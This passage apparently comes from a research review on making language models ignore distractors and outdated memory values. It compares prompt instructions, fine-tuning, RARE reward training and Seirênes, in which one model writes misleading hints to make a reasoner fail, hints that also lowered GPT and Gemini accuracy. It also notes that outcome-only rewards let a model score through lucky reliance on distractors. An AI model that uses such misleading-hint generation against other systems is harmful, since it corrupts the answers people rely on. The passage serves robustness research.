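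Accuracy also fell to 16.5% with 30 values, and in 62% of those trials the model returned an old one. Xie's more plausible explanation is that the network could no longer distinguish so many similar entries, so it didn't suppress the old ones properly. Xie also suggests that small amounts of attention to the 29 old values may add up, but if each gets one ten-billionth of the attention, the total is still negligible. The note-rewriting systems that Zhu and colleagues tested had the opposite problem of forgetting too much.

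### Training and instructing the model

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. AdaptiveMem, a prompt that comes with MemTrapBench, is one example. In Wang and Sun's tests, however, instructions to ignore old values had little effect. Lee and colleagues compared an instruction with three kinds of training. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B on their eleven datasets.

| Method | Random document | Random conversation | Text resembling the question |
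|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 34.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| Training on example answers | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reward for right answers | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reward for right answers, plus RARE | 44.6 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

Instructions made little difference to Qwen3-4B. With text resembling the question, they raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's ordinary average from 26.8 to 33.2, but the whole gain came from the three alignment tests. On the other eight datasets taken together, the model did slightly worse. Its harmonic mean rose from 6.3 to 14.4, but most of that rise came from one tool-use score going from 0.8 to 3.5, a change to which the harmonic mean reacts strongly.

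Training on example answers made Qwen3-4B much worse in every condition. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns from new examples.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and gets a reward for good ones, worked better. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can earn it by relying on a distractor and getting the right answer by luck. Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) also rewards the model for identifying the helpful information in its reasoning. This is possible because the training data include useful hints alongside the distractors.

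Lee and colleagues report an average of 55.5 for the RARE-trained model with random documents, a gain of 55%, but the harmonic mean of its scores on the eleven datasets is only 44.6, a gain of 25%. The other averages in the table match their scores. With the corrected figure, RARE scores 6.5 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning with random documents, but only about two points higher with random conversations and with text resembling the question, the distractors that do the most harm. We also can't tell from these averages how much of the gain comes from ignoring distractors and how much from being better at the tasks, though Lee and colleagues do report that the trained model filtered out more distractors in its written reasoning.

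A fixed set of distractors may become too easy as a model improves. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, avoid this by having one model play two roles. As the adversary, it writes a plausible but misleading hint for a mathematics problem. As the reasoner, it tries to solve the problem both with and without the hint. The adversary's reward is

reward = success rate without the hint − success rate with it

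If the reasoner solves a problem 90% of the time alone and 40% of the time with the hint, the adversary earns a reward of 0.5. If the reasoner solves it only 10% of the time alone, the adversary can earn at most 0.1. The adversary learns to write hints for problems that the reasoner can solve alone but fails when misled. These hints resemble the misleading passages that did the most harm in tests by Amiraz and colleagues. However, the formula doesn't separate misleading hints from hints that change the problem, so it would reward both.

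Trained models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters gained an average of 7.2 to 10.2 points on seven mathematics benchmarks. These gains measure general mathematical ability, so they don't directly show how much the training reduced the harm from irrelevant text. Hints written by the 4-billion-parameter version also lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points.

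The main drawback is the extra computation during training. For example, if the model writes eight answers to the plain problem and eight more for each of four hints, it writes 40 answers where ordinary training would need eight. Zhang and colleagues reduce the waiting time by writing the hints while the model is still solving the plain problem, and they spend less effort on problems the model has already mastered. After training, the model needs no extra steps to answer a question.

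### Matching remedies to failures

Few of these remedies have been tested against each other. Zahn and Chana tested a gate at storage, a critic at retrieval, and both together. The combination did worse than the gate alone on the synthetic facts (93.8% against 100%) because the critic sometimes rejected correct facts. On Wikipedia, it did about as well as the critic alone (98.2% against 97.7%). Lee and colleagues compared an instruction with three kinds of training, and Coleman and colleagues compared summarizing with removal. None of these studies compares better storage or better search with training the model to ignore distractors, so we can't tell from their gains which approach is most worth the effort.

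| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gate at storage, based on source | Search and selection | Depends on knowing which sources to trust |
| ConsistencyGate | Selection, when the model's own notes are false | Can reject many true facts |
| Mixed search with an adaptive selector | Search | Needs retraining for each embedding model |
| Dates and source labels | Search and selection | False labels can mislead the model |
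| Adapting retrieved passages | Use | Extra model calls |
| Removing or hiding old text | Selection and use | The model may need the text later |
| Consolidation of replaced values | Selection | Tested only in a tiny model, and fails with many old values |
| Instructions, such as AdaptiveMem | Selection and use | Almost free, but instructions often have little effect |
| RARE | Selection and use | Needs training data with marked helpful information |
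| Seirênes | Use | Several times as many answers during training |
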